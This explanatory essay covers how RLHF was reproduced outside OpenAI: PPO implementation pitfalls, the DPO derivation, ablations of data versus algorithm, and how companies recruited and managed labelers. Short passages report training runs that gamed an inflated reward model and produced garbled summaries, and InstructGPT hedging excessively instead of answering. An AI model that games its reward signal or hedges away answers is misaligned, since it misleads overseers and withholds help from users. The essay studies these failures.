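The most thorough reproduction is the 2024 study by Huang and colleagues. They wanted to see whether larger models gained more from the training, as OpenAI had reported, so they trained Pythia base models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They repeated the whole pipeline with four random seeds at each size. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time, and quality rose with size. The PPO models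 also beat the supervised ones when the team compared summaries of similar length, so longer answers did not explain the whole gain. (The judge was itself a product of human-feedback training, and may share some of its tastes with the models it was judging.)

They list more than 20 implementation details. Many came from OpenAI's released code, which also cleared up the square root missing from the paper. They had to infer others. For instance, OpenAI had reported a million training episodes, but the dataset held only 116,722 training posts, so they guessed that OpenAI had gone through the posts about eight and a half times. Three of the details show how a small omission can spoil training.

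A common way of padding training texts keeps a model from learning when to stop. The texts in a batch must be the same length, so programmers fill out the shorter ones with a padding token. Many use the end token for this, which also marks the end of an answer. Training ignores padding, so it then ignores the real end of each answer too, and the model's summaries run on. Huang and colleagues avoided this by using a separate padding token. The January 2023 tutorial had used the end token for both purposes.

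Dropout causes a different problem. It switches off random parts of a network during training, which often helps a model to generalise. PPO, however, works by comparing how likely an answer is under the current model with how likely it was when the model produced it:

$$\rho(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

PPO compares each token's probability before and after the model is adjusted. Before the first adjustment the two models are identical, so the ratio of these probabilities should be exactly 1. Dropout randomly disables different parts of the network on each pass, which moves the ratio away from 1. PPO limits its updates when the ratio leaves a narrow range, here 0.8 to 1.2, so this random variation can trigger the limits. The variation also distorts the penalty for drift, which depends on the same probabilities. Turning dropout off removes this source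 of variation.

The third detail is which token's score to use as the reward. A reward model scores every token of an answer, but its training adjusts only the score at the end token. The other scores are meaningless and almost always negative. In one example the score at the end token was 0.65, while two tokens earlier it was −1.83. A program that reads the wrong position therefore trains the model on a score that doesn't reflect labelers' judgments. An answer with no end token has no valid score, so Huang and colleagues gave such answers a fixed −1, which also taught the model to finish within the length limit. The tutorial's code was partly wrong because it read both scores in each pair at the point where the longer summary ended, so the shorter summary's score could come from padding.

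Such errors are easy to miss because the program still runs. Each is also easy to fix once someone has described it, so it counts as codified detail. Huang and colleagues' next finding was harder to express as a setting.

Two of their 1-billion-parameter runs failed, although they used the same code and data as the rest. These runs scored higher than the others on the measure that training maximises. The models had drifted far from their starting point, with divergences of around 50 and 85. At a penalty strength of 0.05, a divergence of 85 subtracted 4.25 points, but the reward model's inflated scores more than offset this. GPT-3.5 preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and the researchers found whole sentences in them run together without spaces. Someone watching only the reward would have kept the worst models, so even a team that had every setting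 still needed the judgment to distrust a rising score.

### What the delay shows

The summarization paper appeared in September 2020, and the version by Havrilla and colleagues, with human ratings, followed more than three years later, in December 2023. The delay suggests that the method was not easy to reproduce at first, though hardly anyone seems to have been trying for much of that time. Huang and colleagues blame subtle implementation details, the difficulty of evaluating general assistants, and slow training runs.

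For roughly the first nine months, outsiders lacked a base model comparable to OpenAI's larger one, until GPT-J provided one in mid-2021. For about the next year and a half, until ChatGPT's launch, anyone with enough computing power could have combined GPT-J with OpenAI's comparisons, yet Havrilla and colleagues knew of no earlier open replication. After ChatGPT made the subject popular, a public attempt followed within six weeks, and results with human ratings came within eleven months of that attempt. By this rough estimate, technical difficulty explains less than a third of the delay. The estimate could be too low, since groups that tried and failed in 2021 or 2022 may have published nothing.

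Anthropic's work is further evidence that a capable team could succeed much sooner. Bai and colleagues had a working assistant by April 2022, built on a 52-billion-parameter model. Unlike OpenAI with InstructGPT, they did no supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers, did not mix ordinary text into the reinforcement learning, and used far larger reward models. They wrote that the only essential steps were collecting human feedback, training a reward model on it and doing the reinforcement learning. If two such different methods worked, success did not depend on knowing all of OpenAI's settings.

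However, Anthropic was not really an outsider, because Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who worked on its assistant, also co-wrote the 2017 and 2019 papers. Its success is equally consistent with the method being easy and with it being hard for anyone who had not done it before.

The open reproductions have a different limitation because they used borrowed data. Huang and colleagues trained on comparisons that OpenAI had collected, and Havrilla and colleagues used OpenAI's and Anthropic's. They showed that outsiders could do the training, but they did not test whether outsiders could recruit labelers, explain the task to them and recognise good work. Neither group reproduced InstructGPT. Huang and colleagues chose summarization partly because short summaries are easier to judge than 800 lines of generated code. To repeat InstructGPT exactly, they would have needed OpenAI's customer prompts and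 the rankings based on them.

The reproductions support the view that codified detail mattered, at least for the training stage. People who had the code and data got results within about a year of trying, without recruiting anyone from OpenAI. The work also took some tacit skill, but people with ordinary machine-learning experience could acquire it in months.

### How DPO removed the reinforcement learning

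In May 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published direct preference optimization, or DPO, which made most of the PPO details irrelevant. It starts from a fact about the objective that Ziegler and colleagues had already used in 2019. For any reward $r$, the model that best balances reward against drift is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

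The ideal model's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by an amount that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. Nobody can calculate it in practice, because that would require a sum over every possible answer. Ziegler and colleagues used the formula only to check how close PPO had come to the best achievable result.

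DPO turns the formula round to express the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Only the difference between two rewards affects the predicted preference, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels out. Substituting the rest into the reward-model loss gives

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

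Here $h_\theta(x,y)$ measures how much more likely training has made an answer than it was under the starting model.

A developer can minimise the DPO loss directly on preference data, much as in supervised fine-tuning. DPO uses no separate reward model, so there is no risk of reading a reward score at the wrong position, and the model doesn't generate answers during training. PPO typically needs three or four models in memory at once, whereas DPO needs only the model being trained and a frozen reference model. Developers still have to choose settings for DPO, but it has far fewer ways to fail silently.

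Basic DPO has no separate reward model, so it learns only from the pairs in its dataset, which may come from an older or different model. PPO can learn from the model's own fresh attempts, because its reward model can score answers that no labeler has seen. This matters because Ziegler and colleagues found that labelers preferred summaries from models trained with fresh comparisons, although results varied a good deal between runs. DPO can use fresh comparisons too, but the developer has to collect them.

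DPO also seems to learn the labelers' preferences less accurately than an ordinary reward model does. Huang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same comparisons in the same order, then tested how well each predicted judgments it had not seen. DPO did worse at all three model sizes and with all four random seeds. They suggest this is partly because a reward model can easily raise a score through its last layer, whereas DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens.

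Those changes are large. With $\beta$ at 0.05, as in their experiment, predicting a 73% preference requires a reward difference of 1. The probability of the preferred answer, relative to the rejected one, must then grow by a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. In their data the median preferred summary had 32 tokens and the median rejected one had 30. If the change were spread evenly over those 62 tokens, each token's probability would have to shift by a factor of about 1.4. That is achievable, but fitting one moderate preference this way changes the model's writing throughout.

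PPO has produced somewhat better models than DPO in some controlled comparisons. But a team without reinforcement-learning experience was often choosing between DPO and a PPO run that might fail. Developers soon used DPO on models as large as Tülu 2, a 70-billion-parameter assistant from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. So many developers could do without PPO from 2023 on that it is harder to argue that skill with it was a lasting advantage.

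### Open tools and complete recipes

By the end of 2023, a newcomer could choose among several free libraries for human-feedback training. The one from Havrilla and colleagues could train models of 70 billion parameters and more. It could also save memory by training only part of a model, so medium-sized models could be trained on a single consumer graphics card. These libraries came with working settings for well-known tasks, so users no longer had to find out for themselves what Rahtz had spent months learning.

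A library does not specify what data to train on, but the next releases did. In November 2024 the Allen Institute for AI published Tülu 3, a full post-training recipe with its data, code, settings, evaluations and finished models. It trains Meta's Llama 3.1 base models in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On the items in the table above, Tülu 3 is more complete than anything OpenAI released. It used another model, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o, to judge answers instead of a large team of labelers, so the open recipe depended on a competitor's finished product.

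Tülu 3 also depended on a base model whose training data Meta had not released. The institute removed that dependence with Olmo 3, which it published in November 2025 in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The release covers the base model's training data, code and intermediate versions as well as the post-training. Outsiders can follow every step from raw text to assistant, which was impossible with InstructGPT.

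The open recipes include training on checkable answers, which Lambert notes now takes a growing share of developers' computing power, so the basic method is again public. Leading companies rarely publish the tasks they train on, the size of their runs or how they combine human and AI judgments, and they can also draw on their users' requests. Since the GPT-4 report, no equivalent of the InstructGPT paper has appeared that outsiders could use to check how much the open recipes are missing. Comparing finished models doesn't answer that question, because their base models differ too.

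The remaining difficulty is ordinary engineering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives the reward-model loss in a few lines of code and places most of the complexity in feeding the data in correctly and spreading the training across many machines. Both tasks require experienced engineers, but any company that has trained its own large base model already employs them.

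## Which part of the training made the most difference when each was tested separately?

In an ablation, researchers change one part of human-feedback training and keep the rest the same to estimate how much that part matters. Ablations are relevant to the dispute about know-how because the parts require different resources. Running PPO well takes skill with reinforcement learning, while getting good preference data takes labelers, or a substitute for them, and a supply of realistic requests.

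*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, is the broadest ablation. The team started with the 13-billion-parameter version of Tülu 2, which the institute had made from Meta's Llama 2 base model by supervised fine-tuning. They varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model, and the prompts used in reinforcement learning. They tested every version on 11 benchmarks in six categories: factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The starting model's overall score, the average of the six categories, was 56.8.

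### Changing one part at a time

The choice of dataset made much more difference than anything else the team changed. They trained the starting model with DPO on 14 datasets, and the scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Six of the datasets contained human judgments, two used votes from websites, and six were synthetic, meaning other models had written or judged the answers.

| What changed | Options compared | Average scores | Difference |
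|---|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Worst and best of 14 datasets, with DPO | 51.5 and 61.0 | 9.5 |
| Algorithm | DPO and PPO, averaged over five datasets | 57.7 and 58.4 | 0.7 |
| Reward model | 13B and 70B parameters, with PPO on the best dataset | 62.2 and 62.8 | 0.6 |
| Prompts for PPO | The best dataset's own, and a mix with more mathematics and code | 62.8 and 62.4 | −0.4 |

The 9.5-point spread exaggerates the importance of data. Much of it comes from the safety category, where one dataset from Chatbot Arena cut the score from 91.8 to 58.1. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors ask a question and vote for the better of two models' answers, and the team suspected that these volunteers prefer more toxic answers. Without the safety category, the spread across the 14 datasets falls to about 5.5 points. A large spread is also more likely among 14 datasets than between two algorithms.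 The median dataset scored 57.2, so choosing the best dataset instead of a typical one added 3.8 points. That is still more than five times the average benefit of PPO over DPO.

In the steps that led to the team's best model, DPO on the best dataset raised the score by 4.2 points, replacing DPO with PPO added another 1.2, and using the larger reward model added a further 0.6. The last gain may be chance. Ivison and colleagues report scores of 62.2 and 61.7 in two comparisons for the same setup, PPO with the smaller reward model, so two runs of one recipe can apparently differ by half a point.

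PPO beat DPO on all five datasets where the team tried both, mostly through better coding, safety and reasoning, though truthfulness fell by 2.5 points. On the best dataset, PPO took three days on a cluster of 256 chips, after ten hours of training the reward model. DPO took nine hours and scored about a point lower.

The reward-model result is odd because the larger model was clearly better at picking answers. When the team generated 16 answers to each question with the starting model and kept the one the reward model scored highest, the average rose by 5.8 points with the smaller reward model and 10.3 with the larger one. This advantage almost disappeared after PPO, except in grade-school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. OpenAI had found something similar with InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for all three sizes of assistant,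 because reward models of that size gave equally strong results in early experiments and training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable.

The choice of prompts helped only when the goal was narrow. Accuracy on the mathematics benchmark rose from 46% to as much as 62% when training used the larger reward models and prompts from that benchmark's training set. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to a general mix slightly lowered the overall score with every reward model.

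All four of these parts belong to the last stage of training, and the earlier stages mattered more. The team also scored the raw Llama 2 model on five of the six categories, where it averaged 37.0. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 59.3, and all the later training together raised it to 64.2. The base model mattered too. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 61.3 after supervised fine-tuning on the same data, 4.5 points above the larger Llama 2 model. Changing to a newer base model was therefore worth slightly more than the best preference dataset. (With Llama 3, DPO then added 2.8 points, PPO 0.8 and a larger reward model 0.9, while the mixed prompts lowered the score by 6.9.)

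Benchmarks are a poor substitute for revenue, since none of the 11 measures whether anyone would pay for the model. They probably also understate the value of preference training, which added only about five points here, whereas labelers clearly preferred InstructGPT to its imitation-only version. The best length of training also depends on the benchmark. When the team trained its best model for three passes through the prompts, the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges the answers, kept rising. Its mathematics score peaked after one pass, and its score for following exact instructions peaked after half a pass. A company has to judge which of these tests is closest to what its users do, and an ablation doesn't measure the value of that judgment.

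### GPT-4 as the labeler

Data made the most difference, but this doesn't show that managing human labelers matters most, because the best dataset, UltraFeedback, had none. It is a free public collection in which 17 models wrote the answers and GPT-4 scored them. Training on it gave a score of 61.0, compared with 58.1 for Anthropic's dataset, which was the best human-labeled one and had more than twice as many comparisons. In the closest thing to a direct test, AlpacaFarm's human judgments gave a score of 56.2 and its GPT-4 judgments 56.9, but the GPT-4 set was twice as large.

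GPT-4 had an advantage in this comparison because it also judged AlpacaEval, so a model that had learned GPT-4's preferences would score well on it. This can't explain the whole result, because about half of UltraFeedback's gain came from truthfulness, which the team measured with separate classifiers.

A more serious objection is that the human datasets were ones companies and researchers had released publicly, and private ones may be better. Llama 2 Chat provides a rough check, because Meta trained it from the same 13-billion-parameter base model using its own data, supervised fine-tuning and PPO. It averaged 57.7 across the benchmarks, compared with 62.8 for the best model from Ivison and colleagues. It scored much higher on truthfulness (88.0 to 72.3) and much lower on reasoning (24.7 to 53.9). Meta may have cared about things these benchmarks miss, but its private data did not give it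 a general lead over a research group using public data.

The team also tested what made UltraFeedback good. They split it by the strength of the models that wrote the answers and trained on 10,000 prompts from each group. The score was 57.3 with answers from the strongest models, 58.1 with those from the middle group, and 57.5 with those from the weakest. They concluded that GPT-4's choices between answers mattered more than the quality of the answers. The way GPT-4 scored the answers also mattered. Picking the better answer by its average score on separate qualities, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, gave 61.0, while using GPT-4's single overall score gave 60.3.

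Averaging separate scores therefore helped as much as replacing DPO with PPO, and a competitor could copy the idea after reading one sentence about it. The judge, GPT-4, is harder to copy because it had itself gone through human-feedback training. Anyone who used it to label data benefited partly from the labelers OpenAI had already paid.

### A million public examples against 13,000 demonstrations

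While developing InstructGPT, OpenAI ran a test that better isolated the effect of the training data. It fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, two public collections of instructions and answers that researchers had built from existing datasets for tasks such as classification and question answering. FLAN had 1.2 million examples and T0 had 96 million, so OpenAI used only a million from T0 to keep the amounts comparable. For each collection, it tried more than one learning rate and kept the version that its reward model scored highest. Both of these versions had seen 896,000 examples.

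Ouyang and colleagues then compared the FLAN and T0 models with GPT-3 fine-tuned on about 13,000 demonstrations from labelers. The FLAN model won 29.8% of its comparisons and the T0 model 26.8%, each plus or minus two points. All three models had the same base and learned by imitation, so the difference must have come almost entirely from the data. The model fine-tuned on demonstrations had trained on only about 200,000 examples, even counting all 16 passes through the data, so quantity does not explain its advantage.

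Labelers preferred the model trained only on demonstrations to the public-data models in 70% to 73% of comparisons. They preferred the finished InstructGPT to that demonstration-only model about as often, 73% of the time. For OpenAI's customers, replacing public data with suitable demonstrations seems to have been worth roughly as much as the whole stage of collecting comparisons, training a reward model and running PPO.

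The demonstrations were inexpensive by a large company's standards. Labelers' answers to their own prompts averaged 38 tokens, a sentence or two, and their answers to customers' prompts averaged 88. The full training set comes to roughly 550,000 tokens, or a little over 400,000 words. A rival that could afford to train a model like GPT-3 could have paid for that much writing many times over, but it would have been less sure what to ask the writers for.

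OpenAI's explanation of the result supports the same conclusion. The makers of public collections favour tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering, but these accounted for only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming accounted for about 57%. The collections also lacked variety, at least in the kinds of request that real users make.

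The test put the FLAN and T0 datasets at a disadvantage because its prompts came from OpenAI's customers. The models trained on those datasets might well have won on prompts from a benchmark of classification tasks. But this was the right test for a company trying to sell to those customers, and for that purpose a small set of relevant examples was more useful than a larger set of less relevant ones.

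### Customers' prompts as an asset

Access to customers' prompts may have carried some of the value if the advantage lay in knowing what customers asked for. Each time people tried early versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website, they saw a notice that the company might train on what they typed. OpenAI left out requests from customers' finished products, removed personal information from the training prompts, and took at most about 200 prompts from each user.

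Customers supplied 11% of the prompts used for the demonstrations, 80% of those used for the reward model, and all of those used for reinforcement learning. The model trained on the demonstrations, which beat FLAN and T0, had therefore learned mostly from prompts that labelers wrote.

OpenAI also asked labelers to write some prompts based on what people applying for access to GPT-3 had said they wanted it for. To protect the applicants' privacy, a separate labeler first turned the applications into vague task descriptions. A company with no product or waiting list would have had to guess at these uses.

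OpenAI did not report a version of InstructGPT trained without customers' prompts, so the prompts' contribution is unknown. It can't be inferred from the weak effect of prompts in the Tülu experiments, because the two setups differed. Ivison and colleagues added mathematics and code prompts to an already varied collection and tested on general benchmarks, whereas OpenAI trained and tested on requests from the same group of people.

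*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) comes closer to OpenAI's situation. The researchers fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter base model from Cohere, using the same training budget but different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. Each version then answered 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users, and GPT-4o compared its answers to those of a Llama model of similar size. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the one with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the one with 70% won 49.9%. The researchers did not tune the mixture, so they regarded these gains as a lower bound.

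The same data did not improve general knowledge. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The researchers took this as a warning that companies could climb the Arena leaderboard without building better models. But if a company's customers resemble Arena's visitors, answering those visitors' requests better is a real improvement. Arena's visitors lean towards software developers, and one released sample of their questions included dozens about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer, so many companies' customers probably don't resemble them.

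This also helps explain why Chatbot Arena's two datasets had the lowest overall scores in the Tülu experiments. Both still raised instruction following by more than six points, more than any other human-labeled dataset did. Training on users' data apparently makes a model produce what those users like, including things a company may not want.

Access to such data is unequal. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of Arena's data, 68 times the share of the leading academic and non-profit laboratories. Fresh data also helps predict what people will ask next, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word the following month. Prompts were an exclusive asset in 2021, but by 2024 the Tülu team could draw on WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public collections of real conversations with chatbots. A company with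 many users still has more requests, and more recent ones, than it could find in public.

### Do later experiments give the same order?

Later ablations also suggest that data matters, though they disagree about what makes it good. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), Pan, Cai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They drew each pair from five answers to the same prompt, ranked by an open reward model, and varied one answer's rank while keeping the other's fixed. On UltraFeedback prompts, improving the preferred answer while keeping the worst as the rejected one raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. Varying the rejected answer while keeping the best as the preferred one moved the score only between 33.6 and 36.5.

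They also tested the quality of the preferred answer separately from the size of the gap between the two answers. Better preferred answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was held roughly constant, while a wider gap added 0.8 to 1.4 points when the preferred answers stayed the same. *AIR* (2025) found a similar effect. With the gaps between answers controlled, pairs whose better answer scored at least 8 gave results 9.35 points higher overall than pairs whose better answer scored 6 or less.

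These results suggest that DPO works largely by imitation. Pan and colleagues tested this by pairing the best answers with rejected ones that the model wrote during training. This version of DPO scored 37.6, and plain supervised fine-tuning on the best answers scored 35.8. On a second, smaller set of prompts, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7. These scores seem to support Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well, provided someone has first picked out the good answers.

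Pan's findings are hard to reconcile with the Tülu team's result that answers from strong models were no better to train on than answers from weak ones. But the Tülu team averaged scores across 11 benchmarks, while Pan's largest gains were on AlpacaEval 2. The Tülu team also sorted answers by which model wrote them, while Pan's group sorted them by each answer's score. Sorting by model is cruder because a strong model can write a bad answer.

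Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, add a reason not to judge data by the quality of its answers alone. Developers often generate several answers to a prompt, select the best, and pair it with one of the others. Generating more answers makes the winner better and the contrast clearer, but because the winners are then all excellent, the data include few comparisons between middling answers, and the reward model learns less about how to rank them. They recommend generating many answers when judgments are scarce and fewer when generation is the bottleneck. Anyone can read and follow this rule, as with most of the findings about good data.

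The choice of formula seems to matter even less than it did in 2024. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared the original DPO with 19 variants on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training each five times on grade-school mathematics. None was significantly better and one was significantly worse. (The best variant scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, which fell short of significance after the correction for testing so many, so a modest improvement could have escaped notice.)

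Training the model on fresh answers matters more than the choice of algorithm. According to *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), DPO performs about as well as GRPO, a newer reinforcement-learning algorithm, when both learn from answers the model has just written. Both do significantly better than DPO on a fixed dataset. Ivison and colleagues had seen a milder version of this effect with PPO when they generated answers in batches eight times as large, so that some were slightly out of date by the time the model learned from them. Training took 12 hours instead of 60, but the average score fell by 0.6 points, nearly as much as the average gap between PPO and DPO. Some of the apparent benefit of a better algorithm may therefore have come from fresher data.

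Algorithms can still make a large difference on the task a developer trains for. In Li's experiments with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on grade-school mathematics ranged from 38.7% to 58.0% depending on the method. On competition mathematics and general reasoning tests, the same models scored within about half a point of each other. Some of the grade-school difference came only from format. One untrained model got 62.9% right under lenient marking but 10.7% when it had to give the answer in the required format.

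The ranking of methods also changed with model size. SimPO, a simplified relative of DPO, was the worst of the preference methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion, where it scored 85.8% to DPO's 83.9%. If rankings can reverse within that range, results from 7- or 13-billion-parameter models are weak evidence about the much larger ones that companies sell. The comparison with FLAN and T0 is the main exception, because OpenAI ran it on the 175-billion-parameter model it was offering to customers.

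## What did managing the labelers involve, and how much did it matter?

If preference data mattered more than the algorithm, a company's skill at getting good judgments from people could have been its main advantage. OpenAI had trouble with this as early as 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues bought comparisons through Scale AI and trained a model that copied sentences from its source instead of summarising it. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, OpenAI's researchers later blamed the copying on low-quality feedback.

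OpenAI's researchers worked more closely with labelers on their 2020 summarization project than they had in 2019. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), they trained new labelers with detailed instructions, kept a channel open for questions and gave labelers feedback. In 2019, labelers picked the best of four samples, and on Reddit summaries a labeler and a researcher made the same choice 38% of the time. In 2020, labelers picked the better of two summaries and agreed with researchers 77% of the time.

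Two people choosing at random would agree on 25% of four-way choices and 50% of two-way choices. The labelers' agreement was therefore about 17% of the way from chance to perfect in 2019, and 54% in 2020. Some of that improvement may have come from easier comparisons. OpenAI also used larger models in 2020, so closer management can't fully explain why the summaries were better.

### Recruiting and screening

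For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a freelance marketplace. To screen candidates, the researchers had them flag sensitive text, rank answers and write replies to delicate prompts. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and marked the replies out of 7. They also asked which topics or cultural groups each candidate could recognise sensitive speech about. They looked for roughly 75% agreement and a mark of 6, but used their own judgement to make the final choice.

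They kept the team small because a few full-time labelers were easier to communicate with. The labelers do not seem to have had rare qualifications. Of the 19 who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35, and about half had an undergraduate degree as their highest level of education. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups.

The work on WebGPT, OpenAI's earlier web-browsing system, was more demanding because contractors had to research questions online, write answers with references, and compare the model's answers. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) describes hiring 10 people from Upwork and then 46 through Surge AI, another data vendor, which supplied about three quarters of the data. Each candidate worked a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They paid contractors by the hour, so nobody earned more by rushing.

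A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, so collecting all 6,209 demonstrations and 21,548 comparisons took roughly 5,100 hours. That is about two and a half years of full-time work for one person, which any serious competitor could afford. But five people produced about half of the data, so they must have worked about 500 hours each, and losing one of them would have reduced the project's supply of data by about a tenth.

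Meta gave the fullest public account of this work when it released Llama 2 in 2023. By then it had turned selection into something like an entrance exam, with four tests:

- a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing
- 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking and writing, with a pass mark of 80% agreement with Meta's criteria
- 31 questions on grading and ranking answers, where candidates had to match the team's preferences on more than 26
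- written responses to at least 6 of 18 prompts, which Meta's staff marked by hand

A competitor could copy the test's format and passing scores in an afternoon. It would still have to write the questions and decide on the right answers, which would require a clear idea of what it wanted its assistant to do.

### Telling labelers what to prefer

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI revised their labeling instructions throughout the project as they found confusing passages and worked out what they wanted to measure. They first asked labelers whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the answer. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer denigrated a protected group or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. Labelers could ask about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

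The published instructions define helpful, truthful and harmless answers, with examples of each. Labelers were to decide borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. These instructions are for the final evaluations, when OpenAI wanted truthfulness and harmlessness to come before helpfulness, the reverse of what it had told labelers while collecting the training data.

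A small choice in the instructions could affect the finished model. OpenAI told labelers to reward humility about what one can know, and InstructGPT then hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, then listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that labelers had favoured hedged answers and that the reward model had learned to favour them too. They could see the problem only after training a model and reading its answers.

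How much of a conversation labelers see can also bias their ratings. John Schulman told Patel that OpenAI tended to train on one message at a time instead of a whole conversation. A labeler who sees only one message may find a short reply or a clarifying question incomplete next to an answer that covers every possibility. Schulman thought this might be one reason chatbots are so wordy, though he added that people often like long, structured answers.

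Labelers found chat easier to judge than text completion, so they relied less on instructions once OpenAI switched to it. This was a valuable discovery, but OpenAI could not keep it secret because anyone who used ChatGPT could see the format.

The WebGPT team (Nakano and colleagues) gave labelers a detailed procedure to remove ambiguity. Labelers watched a video, read a long instruction document, marked how well the references supported each claim in an answer, and rated the answers on several qualities before giving an overall verdict. The team used only the overall verdict in training, and even merged "much better" with "better". Training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings as well did not significantly improve its accuracy. The procedure may still have helped by making labelers read carefully.

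The preferences that labelers learned from these instructions at least made sense to other people. OpenAI hired new contractors, gave them about a page of guidance, and asked them to compare WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted answers on Reddit. They preferred WebGPT's 69% of the time. (Some of the Reddit answers were low-effort, and the difference in style may have given away which was which.)

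### Checking the work

Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 project mixed in quality-control questions and discarded the work of labelers who did badly on them. They noted that the number of labels they reported therefore understated the human work involved. InstructGPT's researchers had less opportunity to catch mistakes because, to save money, they usually had only one person label each comparison. WebGPT's researchers labeled about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every labeler. Researchers and labelers agreed 74% of the time, and labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

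Meta had content managers read the labelers' written examples and approve those that followed the guidelines. The managers corrected small faults themselves and sent worse examples back with comments.

Meta began with public instruction data but found that much of it lacked variety and quality. It replaced millions of these examples with several thousand from its own vendors, and its results improved notably. It stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540. When it compared 180 of them with the model's own answers, the model's were often just as good. Meta concluded that it could shift labelers' effort from writing demonstrations to comparing the model's answers.

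Meta found that data from different vendors and labeling platforms could produce models of markedly different quality. This is the most direct evidence that managing labelers affected the product. But Meta named no vendors, gave no figures and did not explain the difference. The better vendors might have had better people, stricter checks or a better understanding of the task. A company that knew to compare vendors could still switch to the best one without learning how that vendor worked.

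*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also supports careful checking. It reports that reward models tended to learn superficial cues, such as formatting, when a dataset mixed pairs reflecting opposite preferences. Clear labeling rules and verified data improved the models substantially. Models that labeled data under human guidance, with relevant examples to consult, matched a trusted set of human labels better than people or models working alone.

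Checking has also become harder as chatbots have improved. Schulman suspected that some labelers paste their tasks into a favourite chatbot and submit its answers. A company paying for human judgment may then receive the output of a competitor's model instead. He thought this might partly explain why chatbots sound alike.

### Collecting new comparisons as the model changes

A reward model learns from answers written by one version of an assistant. Training then produces a new version that writes differently, and the reward model's scores can quickly become less accurate on the new answers. The 2019 team had seen a related problem in its labelers. When they rated answers from 1 to 10, their standards drifted as the model's answers changed, and even good labelers used the scale differently from one another. Asking them to pick the best answer instead avoided both problems.

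Meta dealt with the problem by collecting comparisons every week. Labelers wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and said how much better their choice was. Meta used the comparisons to update its reward models and train a better assistant, then gave labelers the latest version before the next round of training. It produced five versions this way and collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 66 times as many as WebGPT had. The reward models were still improving as the data grew.

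Meta's reward model for helpfulness was much more accurate when the labeler strongly preferred one answer. It predicted the labeler's choice 80.7% of the time when the labeler had rated one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when the labeler had rated the difference negligible or was unsure. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

To run this cycle, a company needs labelers available every week, a way to give them each new model, and staff who can act on the results before the next batch. This takes organisational skill that money alone would not provide immediately. Still, Meta trained Llama 2 between January and July 2023, so a large company probably did not need years of practice. OpenAI had also skipped much of the cycle for InstructGPT, because most of its comparisons were between answers from supervised models and only some included answers from models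 trained with PPO.

Despite the huge collection, Llama 2 Chat did not generally outperform the best Tülu model of the same size, which was trained on public data.

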